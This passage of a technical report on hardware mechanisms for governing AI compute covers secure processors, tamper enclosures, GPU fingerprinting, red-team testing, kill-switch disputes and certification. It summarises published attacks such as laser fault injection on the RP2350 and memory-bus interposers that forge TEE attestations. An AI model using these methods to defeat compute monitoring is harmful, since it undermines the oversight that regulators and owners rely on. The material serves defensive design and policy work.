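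The company advises storing each secret bit in the readable memory as a pair, either 01 or 10, because both pairs look the same when combined. This doubles the memory needed. A better microscope technique might separate the two bits, so the company also recommends spreading a secret over a larger block and hashing the block to recover it.

A second challenge offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the chip's encryption. After almost six months without a winner, Raspberry Pi removed one of the defences and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*).

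A fault attack soon succeeded against the A4 version. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described a laser attack that worked with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. The chip's owner can permanently disable debugging in one-time memory, but a register lets trusted software override that setting. The researchers used a laser to change two bits of the register, which re-enabled debugging and exposed the secret. A secure processor should have no register that can override this permanent setting.

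The attack needed about $250,000 of laboratory equipment and destructive preparation of the chip. The equipment is expensive for extracting one secret, but reusing it across a fleet lowers the cost per chip. If one laboratory bench could process a chip a day (an invented rate), 100 benches costing $25 million could process 10,000 chips in 100 days, or $2,500 of equipment per chip. The preparation would also leave obvious marks, but these would reveal the attack only if someone inspected the chips.

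### Intercepting memory traffic

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), which encrypt a program's memory. Each left the processor intact and attacked its connection to memory using an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Approximate equipment cost | Protection undermined |
|---|---|---|---|
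| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's confidential computing |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, whereas Battering RAM redirected it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000, but they built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

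The underlying weakness was deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer cannot read the data but can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used this to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false attestations for programs running with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forgery contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

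With the same key, Chuang and colleagues undermined Nvidia's attestations without attacking an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine attestation from an accelerator in another computer as their own, while running their work unprotected. They also extracted signing keys from a program on AMD's newest server processors. The program was written to run in constant time, but this does not hide memory traffic.

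Neither manufacturer plans a fix for existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption circuit. Nobody can rely on these TEEs alone where the operator is the suspect, as in AI governance, because any owner of AI accelerators can afford a $1,000 attack.

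A secure processor should therefore keep its private keys, current totals and working memory on its own chip. If sensitive data has to leave the chip, the processor should encrypt every write with a fresh nonce and detect altered or replayed data. Adding an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code to each 64-byte block takes 25% more memory. Intel's older design for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel weakened the protection to support a terabyte. A small monitor needs only a few megabytes, so its designers have no reason to make that compromise.

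The borrowed Nvidia attestation shows that the accelerator and the secure processor must also identify each other. An auditor should receive a single statement covering both identities and the encrypted connection between the two devices. The authority should accept statements only from registered devices at known sites. Otherwise, an attacker could use one stolen key to vouch for a hidden machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE services have begun adopting similar device lists and location checks.

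### Seals, meshes and self-destruction

An enclosure makes it harder to attach an interposer or aim a laser. The simplest kind only has to show that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear materials. They think adapting them would take 2 to 10 person-years. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

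Other enclosures detect an intrusion as it happens. Some have a fine conductive mesh in their walls, and a circuit detects the change in resistance or capacitance that drilling would cause. Another design fills the casing with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect. Tests of the radio prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes, so its sensitivity to other materials is unproven.

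The casing can also supply a key. Tiny manufacturing differences give each mesh its own electrical properties, which the device measures and turns into a secret key whenever it needs one. Opening the casing changes the measurements and destroys the key, even if there is no battery. Petrie and Aarne point out several weaknesses:

- Deriving the key might take seconds, while stopping some attacks takes milliseconds.
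- The key has to pass through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there.
- If the key's purpose is to decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs, a single leaked copy of that firmware could free every accelerator.

The response to an intrusion depends on the rule being enforced. Erasing the keys protects model weights and prevents forged attestations. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal would prompt an investigation.

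Promises about future use require a way to disable the accelerator for good. Designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses, one-time switches that close permanently, through its arithmetic circuits. This needs a new chip design, and Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated ion beam could repair the switches. A capacitor that sends a destructive surge through the chip would be easier to add to existing designs. Petrie and colleagues also consider a reactive material that would burn the chip, but this raises manufacturing and safety problems.

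### Heat, repairs, false alarms and batteries

The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic cards, whereas an Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. The temperature difference across a layer that heat has to pass through is:

ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

Here P is the power in watts, L the thickness of the layer, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Petrie and colleagues calculate that 700 watts from an 820 mm² chip would create a temperature difference of about 42°C across two centimetres of copper, which is tolerable. The sensing layer is the greater problem, because copper conducts heat more than a thousand times better than a plastic film. Even a tenth of a millimetre of film (with k = 0.3) would add about 285°C.

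An ordinary plastic-backed mesh therefore cannot go between the chip and its cooler. The cooler has to be inside the enclosure, with pipes through the wall or a heat exchanger at the boundary. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool.

The need for repairs is a reason to keep enclosures small. If 5% of accelerators failed each year (an invented rate), a sealed rack of 72 would have a 98% chance of at least one failure in its first year and would lose about 16 accelerators in five years. The owner would have to install spares at the start or open the rack regularly, and every opening is a chance to tamper. An attacker could also reach all 72 accelerators by breaking into one casing. But small enclosures have to fit closely around each model of accelerator, so they take longer to design.

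More sensors make an intrusion harder to hide but cause more false alarms. Suppose each enclosure has 20 sensors, any of which can destroy the accelerator, and each sensor misfires on average once in 10,000 years. An owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose 20 a year, worth $600,000 at $30,000 each. A staged response would waste fewer accelerators. One alarm could erase the keys and stop the accelerator until an inspector arrived, and only a second, independent alarm would destroy it. But an attacker who disabled all but one sensor could avoid the destruction.

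Active sensors need a battery whenever the main power is off. A 1,000 milliamp-hour battery would last about 11 years if the sensors drew 10 microamps, but only 14 months if they drew 100. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, losing battery power triggers the tamper response, since an attacker could otherwise wait for the sensors to lose power. A spare accelerator left in a warehouse could therefore destroy itself when its battery ran out. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the battery could go outside the enclosure to make it easy to replace, though the device would then need a second power source during the change.

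### What the designers concede about states

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best secure enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could, and that the cost of defeating each additional device was hard to estimate. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures that have the highest US certification and that nobody has publicly broken, but Petrie and Aarne do not take this as proof that the enclosures would withstand a state. They also warn that a state involved in the design could plant a weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular laser attack.

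This concession most weakens the case for using self-destruction to hold a state to a treaty after it has expelled the inspectors. Verification during the treaty can tolerate a weaker enclosure. Until someone measures the cost per device, a government should assume that self-disablement would only delay a determined state, and for an unknown time.

### Recognising a chip without a stored key

If attackers can extract keys, an auditor might instead recognise the accelerator by its physical quirks. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could tell apart nominally identical graphics processors by small differences in the speed of their execution units. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI accelerators.

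One fingerprinting program makes the processing units in a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on manufacturing differences, so it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets random delays in the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale. An auditor would later send one of the unused seeds, so that the owner could not replay an old fingerprint.

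Tee and Happel ran the program 480 times on 24 Nvidia H200s, using two seeds. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3–99.5%). Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5–100%). At 98.8%, an auditor would misidentify about 120 chips in a fleet of 10,000, and a larger fleet would probably contain more near-matches. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay stable across temperatures and over a chip's lifetime.

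The accuracy figures also depend on the owner being honest. The method fails if an owner can simulate the chip quickly enough, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that ruling this out would require repeated attempts to break the method.

Proving location is harder still because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner made the program run 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, they would gain 29 milliseconds and could move the chip 2,900 kilometres without its reply arriving any later. Registration would also occupy each chip for almost 12 hours, assuming eight recorded runs for each of 1,825 seeds, enough for one check a day for five years.

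Fingerprinting may be more promising as a way for the secure processor to confirm that it is still attached to its own accelerator. This check needs no long-distance timing, and the processor has to recognise only one chip. The keys would still be needed, because a fingerprint doesn't show which firmware is running.

### Setting up a red-team test

A red team is a group hired to attack a system as a real opponent would. Its members should have everything a hostile state could obtain, including the full design, the source code, AI tools and plenty of finished devices to destroy. At least two teams should work independently for about a year, with access to lasers and ion beams. The pay must also be high enough to attract specialists. A $20,000 prize suits a one-dollar chip but is too small when 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, worth $300 million in total, are at stake.

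The test should have four parts:

1. The teams look for any successful attack, and record its cost and the number of devices they ruined.
2. They repeat their best attack on 20 fresh devices against the clock. This gives the cost and time for each further device, and the share of accelerators that the attack destroys.
3. They open and reseal 59 enclosures, which the organisers mix with untouched ones. If inspectors recognise all 59, the organisers can be 95% confident that inspectors would catch at least 95% of enclosures opened with the same methods.
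4. Separately, the supplier runs devices in ordinary data centres to count false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 misfires each year takes about 3,000 device-years without a false alarm, such as 6,000 devices for six months.

One broken device at the end of a year's work in a $250,000 laboratory should not fail a design by itself. These results should:

- **Any rule:** the team runs unsigned or retired firmware without leaving marks that inspectors recognise, or uses a secret from one device to impersonate another.
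- **Rules that rely on inspection:** inspectors miss any of the 59 opened enclosures.
- **Rules that can stop the accelerator:** the accelerator keeps working after the team removes or disables its secure processor.
- **Protection against smugglers:** freeing each further accelerator costs less than the extra price that an unmonitored one fetches on the black market.
- **Protection against a state that leaves a treaty:** the measured rate would let it free a militarily useful number of accelerators before the other parties could respond. If they needed six months, and 100 trained people could free 10,000 accelerators in three, the design fails.

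## Auditing and grading a candidate processor

Attack tests measure how hard it is for an owner to defeat the secure processor, which is what a regulator wants to know. They give the owner little evidence about whether a manufacturer or government could use the device to copy model weights, spoil a training run or shut down a data centre. The owner wants evidence that the device has no functions that would allow this, which is harder to provide than evidence that attacks fail.

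### What an owner should be able to check

Davidad made the owner's protection part of the definition of flexHEG. The table turns his conditions into possible features and tests.

| Condition | A design that could meet it | A test for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| No covert surveillance, whatever firmware anyone installs later | The processor has no outside connection of its own, and its messages have a short, fixed format | Record everything the device sends for a month and account for every byte |
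| No interference with the owner's data | The interlock passes data on unchanged or not at all | Add a checksum to the data before it reaches the interlock and verify it on arrival |
| Core functions work in an isolated facility | Rules, licences and signed time arrive over a link that carries data only inwards | Disconnect every outgoing link and confirm that work continues |
| Limits on use come only from disclosed policies | The device accepts a rule only with proof that it appears in a public log | Offer a fully signed but unpublished rule, which the device should refuse |
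| The authorities can permanently give up certain powers | One-time memory closes off a whole class of rules | Offer a rule of that class with every signature, which the device should refuse |

Davidad would apply the condition about isolated facilities even to location checks. Satellites would broadcast authenticated signals, and the device would use them to work out its position without sending anything. An owner could record the signals in one country and replay them in another, so the device would need a trustworthy clock to detect the delay.

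The condition about disclosed policies has a gap, because Davidad would let a policy include confidential data, such as the questions in a security evaluation. An owner therefore could not rule out a hidden trigger, such as a question that only one company's models would fail. This risk would be lower if an auditor the owner trusts could read the confidential part.

### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

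On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technologies were already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that the regulator asked for explanations and "relevant proof materials".

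None of these accounts includes evidence of a backdoor. But NVIDIA could do little more than deny that there was one, because outsiders cannot examine a closed chip with tens of billions of transistors for hidden functions.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a built-in mechanism outside the user's control is a single point of failure and a permanent flaw that hackers will eventually exploit. The post accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. MLex covered the post on 6 August in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

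NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and kept copies of the keys to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which also opposes the Chip Security Act, notes that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. The Center says a flaw discovered in 1994 allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

The flaw in the Clipper chip that Matt Blaze of AT&T published that year helped users keep the government out. Each message carried a field from which the government could recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to show that the field was genuine. A user could try random fields and find a false one that passed the check after about 65,000 attempts. The chip is a warning to regulators as well as owners, because its secret design used a check too short to secure the access the government wanted.

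Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check is not a backdoor. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, whereas the location software would be public and under the owner's control. The software could locate a chip to within about 50 miles but could not read or stop the chip's work. The fund also says that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes, like the June text, only does not require them.

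Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* agrees that verifying a chip's location by timing signals requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It suggests that NVIDIA's underlying concern is losing overseas customers' trust. The Chinese summons gives that concern some support, because the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

These replies work for location checks but not for a secure processor that enforces licences. Such a processor can stop an accelerator against its owner's wishes, so it is a kill switch in NVIDIA's sense, even if its designers describe it openly. Rohlf compares the idea to digital rights management, which enforces a publisher's restrictions on a customer's own device.

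Supporters therefore have to show that the owner gets something in return. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a co-author of the flexHEG reports compares the hardware to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell because buyers could check the mileage. An AI developer could similarly prove that a model had passed a safety test, without handing the model over. The hardware could also protect model weights from theft. These are real benefits for an owner who chooses to prove such things, but they are a weaker justification for a compulsory licence.

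NVIDIA's strongest argument is its warning about a single point of failure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the same concern about putting all enforcement in one enclosed processor. Requiring several governments' signatures makes deliberate misuse harder, but a bug in firmware that every device runs could still stop all the devices at once.

NVIDIA has since announced a wider compliance programme, on 30 November 2026, that makes its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign neoclouds. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that US government audits use its records. Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

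A compulsory tool differs from the optional, user-controlled software that NVIDIA defended in 2025, though it is still neither secret nor a kill switch. Whether a function is in software or hardware matters less to an owner than what it can do, who can use it and whether outsiders can verify both.

### Checking for hidden functions

Publishing the design lets every party search it for backdoors. It also exposes honest mistakes. Outsiders found leaks in Caliptra's open signature circuit within about a year, whereas the leak in Infineon's closed library lasted 14 years. But the parties can't tell from a published design what the factory built, and some parts, such as the noise source and memory blocks, may remain unpublished.

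Firmware is easier to check than silicon. If the build is reproducible, each party can compile the published source code and get the same file, byte for byte. An auditor can then compare the file's hash with the one in the device's attestation.

Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips. A laboratory strips each chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and uses software to look for differences from the design. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four chips with 40 small planted changes. They found 37, including every change in the chips made on 40-nanometre and older processes. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features.

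This is a good reason to make the small trusted core on an older, slower process and to put the fast circuits on a separate chip.

Imaging can still miss changes that leave the wiring untouched. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that altering only the doping, the chemical treatment that determines how each transistor behaves, could weaken a random number generator while still letting it pass its tests. Other researchers later found ways to see such changes under a microscope, so a contract should require the laboratory to examine the doping as well as the wiring.

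Random sampling also protects regulators better than owners. A cheat has to alter many devices to evade a cap on computation, but a spy might need to alter only a few. If 10 of 10,000 chips contained a hidden transmitter, imaging 300 chosen at random would have only a 26% chance of finding any. Imaging destroys the chip, so an owner cannot check every device this way.

Someone might also swap devices after the sampling. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of device identities and public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. A substitute device with a new key would not appear in them.

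Reprogrammable chips, or FPGAs, make it harder to plant a backdoor at the factory because the manufacturer does not know which part of the chip will hold the keys, and the parties can rearrange the circuits without changing their function. But the circuitry that loads the configuration is fixed and can have flaws. In 2020, researchers described Starbleed, a flaw in how one family of Xilinx FPGAs protected their configuration files. The manufacturer could not fix it in chips already sold. FPGAs are also slower and larger than dedicated circuits.

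### Two votes out of three

Majority voting among processors from three manufacturers, described earlier as a defence against glitches, can also guard against backdoors. (Petrie and Aarne's report prints "¾ voting", but with three processors they presumably mean two out of three.)

Suppose each processor has an independent 5% chance of being under a hostile party's control. The chance that at least two of the three are compromised is:

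3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Forbidden work could get through | Someone could block permitted work | At least one processor could leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two, and both must approve | 0.25% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Three, and two must approve | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Three, and all must approve | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |

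Requiring all three processors to approve is best for a regulator who cares only about enforcement, but it lets any one manufacturer sabotage the accelerator. Majority voting protects both sides against a single bad processor, but it does not protect secrets, because each processor that sees the owner's data could leak it. The processors should therefore see as little of that data as possible, and none should have its own outside connection.

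Majority voting also reduces stoppages from ordinary breakdowns. If each processor failed once in ten years and took a week to replace, 10,000 accelerators with one processor each would have about 1,000 stoppages a year. With three processors each, they would have about 12.

These numbers are valid only if the failures are independent. If all three processors run the same firmware, one bug can cause errors in all of them. A faulty processor could also stop the other two by short-circuiting a shared power supply or flooding a shared connection, so each processor needs its own power supply and connection.

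The auditor can count the processors' votes on attestations by requiring two valid signatures. Counting votes to stop the accelerator requires a circuit on the device, and an attacker could target that circuit instead of the processors. The circuit should be simple enough for every party to check under a microscope.

### What FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria certify

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for devices that perform cryptography. Accredited laboratories test each product, and NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency issue the certificates. The standard has four levels.

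| Level | Main physical requirements | Value against a hostile owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Some, if inspectors visit |
| 3 | A hard casing, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover | Moderate |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Highest, but not proof against a state |

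Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating on sale in April 2025. A product's overall rating is its lowest rating in any area, so a buyer should also check the separate rating for physical security, which may be higher.

Even Level 4 leaves out much of what a secure processor needs. The supplier sets the boundary of the tested module and could leave out the connection to the accelerator. A tested device has to erase its keys when someone breaks in, but it does not have to stop an accelerator. The laboratory does not compare the silicon with the design to look for backdoors. As published in 2020, NIST's supplement on side channels listed no approved tests for them, so a buyer should ask which leakage tests the laboratory ran.

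The standard also assumes that the device's administrator, called the crypto officer, can be trusted to load keys and change settings. An AI accelerator's crypto officer would probably work for its owner.

The certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions. If the monitoring rules were part of the certified module, every new rule could require another review. It would be better to certify the core that checks signatures and holds keys, and to keep the rules outside it.

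Certificates for the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, stayed active only until 21 September 2026 under NIST's transition schedule. A supplier that advertises "FIPS 140 Level 4" in late 2026 should therefore say which version it means and give the certificate number.

Common Criteria, an international standard, covers a wider range of products. The supplier writes a security target listing the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them, and a laboratory checks those claims. Governments or industry groups can also write a protection profile, a standard set of claims for one type of product.

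The EAL1 to EAL7 ratings measure how much evidence the laboratory examined, not how strong the product is. The evidence ranges from basic tests at EAL1 to formal mathematical descriptions of the design at EAL7. A separate rating, AVA_VAN, measures how capable an attacker the laboratory imitated, and its highest level is 5. Neither rating covers threats that the security target leaves out. Laboratories can also miss threats that the target includes, as happened with the certified chips that leaked their keys.

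Common Criteria is also changing, so certificates may refer to version 3.1 or to the 2022 edition. In February 2025, an EU-wide scheme called EUCC replaced the national schemes of EU countries. EUCC certificates last at most five years, but an accelerator's owner might keep a secure processor for longer. China does not belong to the main international agreement on recognising certificates, so a US–China treaty would need its own arrangement.

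Petrie and Aarne suggest a process similar to FIPS 140-3 for secure processors. A new Common Criteria protection profile might work better, because the parties could name the owner, the manufacturer and a foreign government as attackers. The profile should also set limits on false alarms and require random chip imaging, which neither standard currently provides.

### Five existing designs against the list

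The grades below combine the 2024 and 2025 requirements. They rest on these documents:

- **TPM 2.0 chip:** the Trusted Computing Group's specification, with timing measurements by Moghimi and colleagues.
- **OpenTitan:** the project's documentation for its first chip design, Earl Grey.
- **Caliptra:** CHIPS Alliance's specifications for version 2.
- **NVIDIA's on-GPU processors:** AdaCore's account of their firmware, and the descriptions by Petrie and by Petrie and Aarne. These concern the H100 and Blackwell, and Rubin may differ.
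- **Network card:** Petrie and Aarne's description of NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, and NVIDIA's data sheets for the ConnectX family.

"Unsettled" means that these documents leave the point open, so the supplier would have to provide evidence.

| Requirement | TPM 2.0 chip | OpenTitan | Caliptra 2 | NVIDIA's on-GPU processors | ConnectX-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can run monitoring code | No; fixed commands | Yes | Yes, on a companion core | Yes, if NVIDIA signs it | Yes, within limits |
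| Closed debugging | Unsettled; varies by product | Yes | Partly; has an unlock procedure | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Partly; the maker sets the update rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secure boot; rollback protection unsettled |
| Updates need several parties' approval | No | No | Partly; manufacturer and owner | No | No |
| Measurements of the accelerator | No | No | No | Yes, reportedly full access | Partly; misses NVLink |
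| Speed | Licences only; about 0.12 seconds per signature | Licences, reports and sampled checks | Licences, reports and sampled checks | Unsettled | 100 GB/s; Rubin needs 225 GB/s each way |
| Real-time clock | No; stops without power | No; timers only | No; timers only | Unsettled; can count cycles | Unsettled |
| Random numbers | Yes; quality varies | Partly; the chipmaker adds the noise source | Partly; the chipmaker adds the noise source | Unsettled | Unsettled |
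| Resistance to side channels | Partly; a certified chip leaked | Partly; finished chips need tests | Partly; gaps in ML-DSA masking | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Quantum-resistant signatures | Unsettled; varies by product | Yes, if switched on | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Outside audit | Partly; open specification, mostly closed chips | Mostly; some factory parts closed | Mostly; the surrounding chip may be closed | No | No |
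| Resistance to glitches | Varies; see the certificate | Partly; finished chips need tests | Partly; finished chips need tests | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Lockstep | Unsettled | Yes; two cores | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Protected storage | A few kilobytes, with counters | 1 MB of flash; logs go elsewhere | Fuses; logs go elsewhere | Probably some; amount unknown | Unsettled |

No candidate combines good access to the accelerator with a design that outsiders can audit. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open, but neither has a connection for monitoring an AI workload. NVIDIA's on-GPU processors may have access to everything in the chip, but their design is closed and NVIDIA alone decides which firmware they run. The network card's access falls between these two extremes, and its design is also closed.

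A TPM cannot run the rules, but it could do a small part of the job, such as signing the hash of a usage log and keeping a counter that an owner cannot turn back.

NVIDIA could fill in many of the open cells in its columns by publishing documents or letting auditors test finished chips. Some of the answers may be favorable, but neither step would change who signs the firmware, so a rival state would still have reason to object.

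### What OpenTitan would need

OpenTitan has the fewest gaps that a designer cannot fill with known parts. Suppose a regulator wants to use it to enforce a 30-day licence. It already has secure boot, closed debugging and a duplicated core, and its code is open. Its alert system can also respond to tamper sensors by erasing secrets. A designer would have to make five changes:

1. **Replace the approval rules.** The permanent boot code should require several parties' signatures on the second program, which means making a new chip. The designer should also remove the commands that transfer ownership or scrap the chip without authorisation.
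2. **Add a real-time clock.** It needs backup power and protection from tampering.
3. **Supply the noise source.** The designer must provide it along with its stochastic model.
4. **Connect it to the accelerator.** Pairing the two chips cryptographically depends on the accelerator's manufacturer.
5. **Add the enclosure.** OpenTitan's defences against glitches cannot protect the connection to the accelerator or an external battery.

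This would be enough for licences, but a cap on training computation would also require an interlock. OpenTitan's protected encryption circuit takes 72 clock cycles to encrypt a 16-byte block with a 256-bit key. At 100 MHz, that is about 22 megabytes per second, roughly 20,000 times too slow for the 450 gigabytes per second that pass through a Rubin's network connection. The designer would need separate encryption engines that take their keys from OpenTitan. NVLink would need its own interlock.

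OpenTitan could serve as the small trusted core, with a separate checker for the arithmetic. OpenTitan's one megabyte of flash cannot hold months of logs, so an ordinary drive would store them and a hash tree would protect them.

With these additions, the regulator would have a new product. OpenTitan's existing tests and reviews would still be useful evidence about the unchanged parts, but the new boot code, the interlock and the finished silicon would need their own audit.

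### Time and money

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a purpose-built processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years. This excludes the enclosure and the software that checks AI workloads, which a complete system also needs.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Study existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Design the processor block | 10–40 |
| Adapt tamper-evident enclosures | 2–10 |
| Create a language for describing workloads, and ways to check the descriptions | About 20 |
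| Translate accelerator programs into that language | About 4 |
| Write basic rule checks | 4 |
| Explore more sophisticated checks | 10 or more |

The estimates add up to between 42 person-years (the lower figures, without the sophisticated checks) and at least 92 (the upper figures, with them). At an invented rate of $400,000 per person-year, that would be about $17 million to $37 million, excluding the cost of making chips or paying attackers to test them. The Institute for Progress essay proposes a similar budget, about $30 million over three years, for a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to develop the prototype into a product.

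Twenty engineers could do 40 person-years of design in two years if they could divide the work perfectly, but adding people would not shorten the wait for the factory to make the chip. Raspberry Pi's corrected chip came out about a year after the original, so the schedule should allow for at least one redesign after the first attack tests. The 2025 estimates may not reflect how much AI agents can now speed up coding and formal proofs, but agents do less to shorten manufacturing or long-term reliability tests.

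Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. That date looks unrealistic for a purpose-built processor, since nobody had publicly described a complete one by late 2026. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could be ready sooner if integration is straightforward. The study of existing network cards should therefore come first, because it is cheap and would show whether a manufacturer is willing to disclose enough of its design for outsiders to trust the result.
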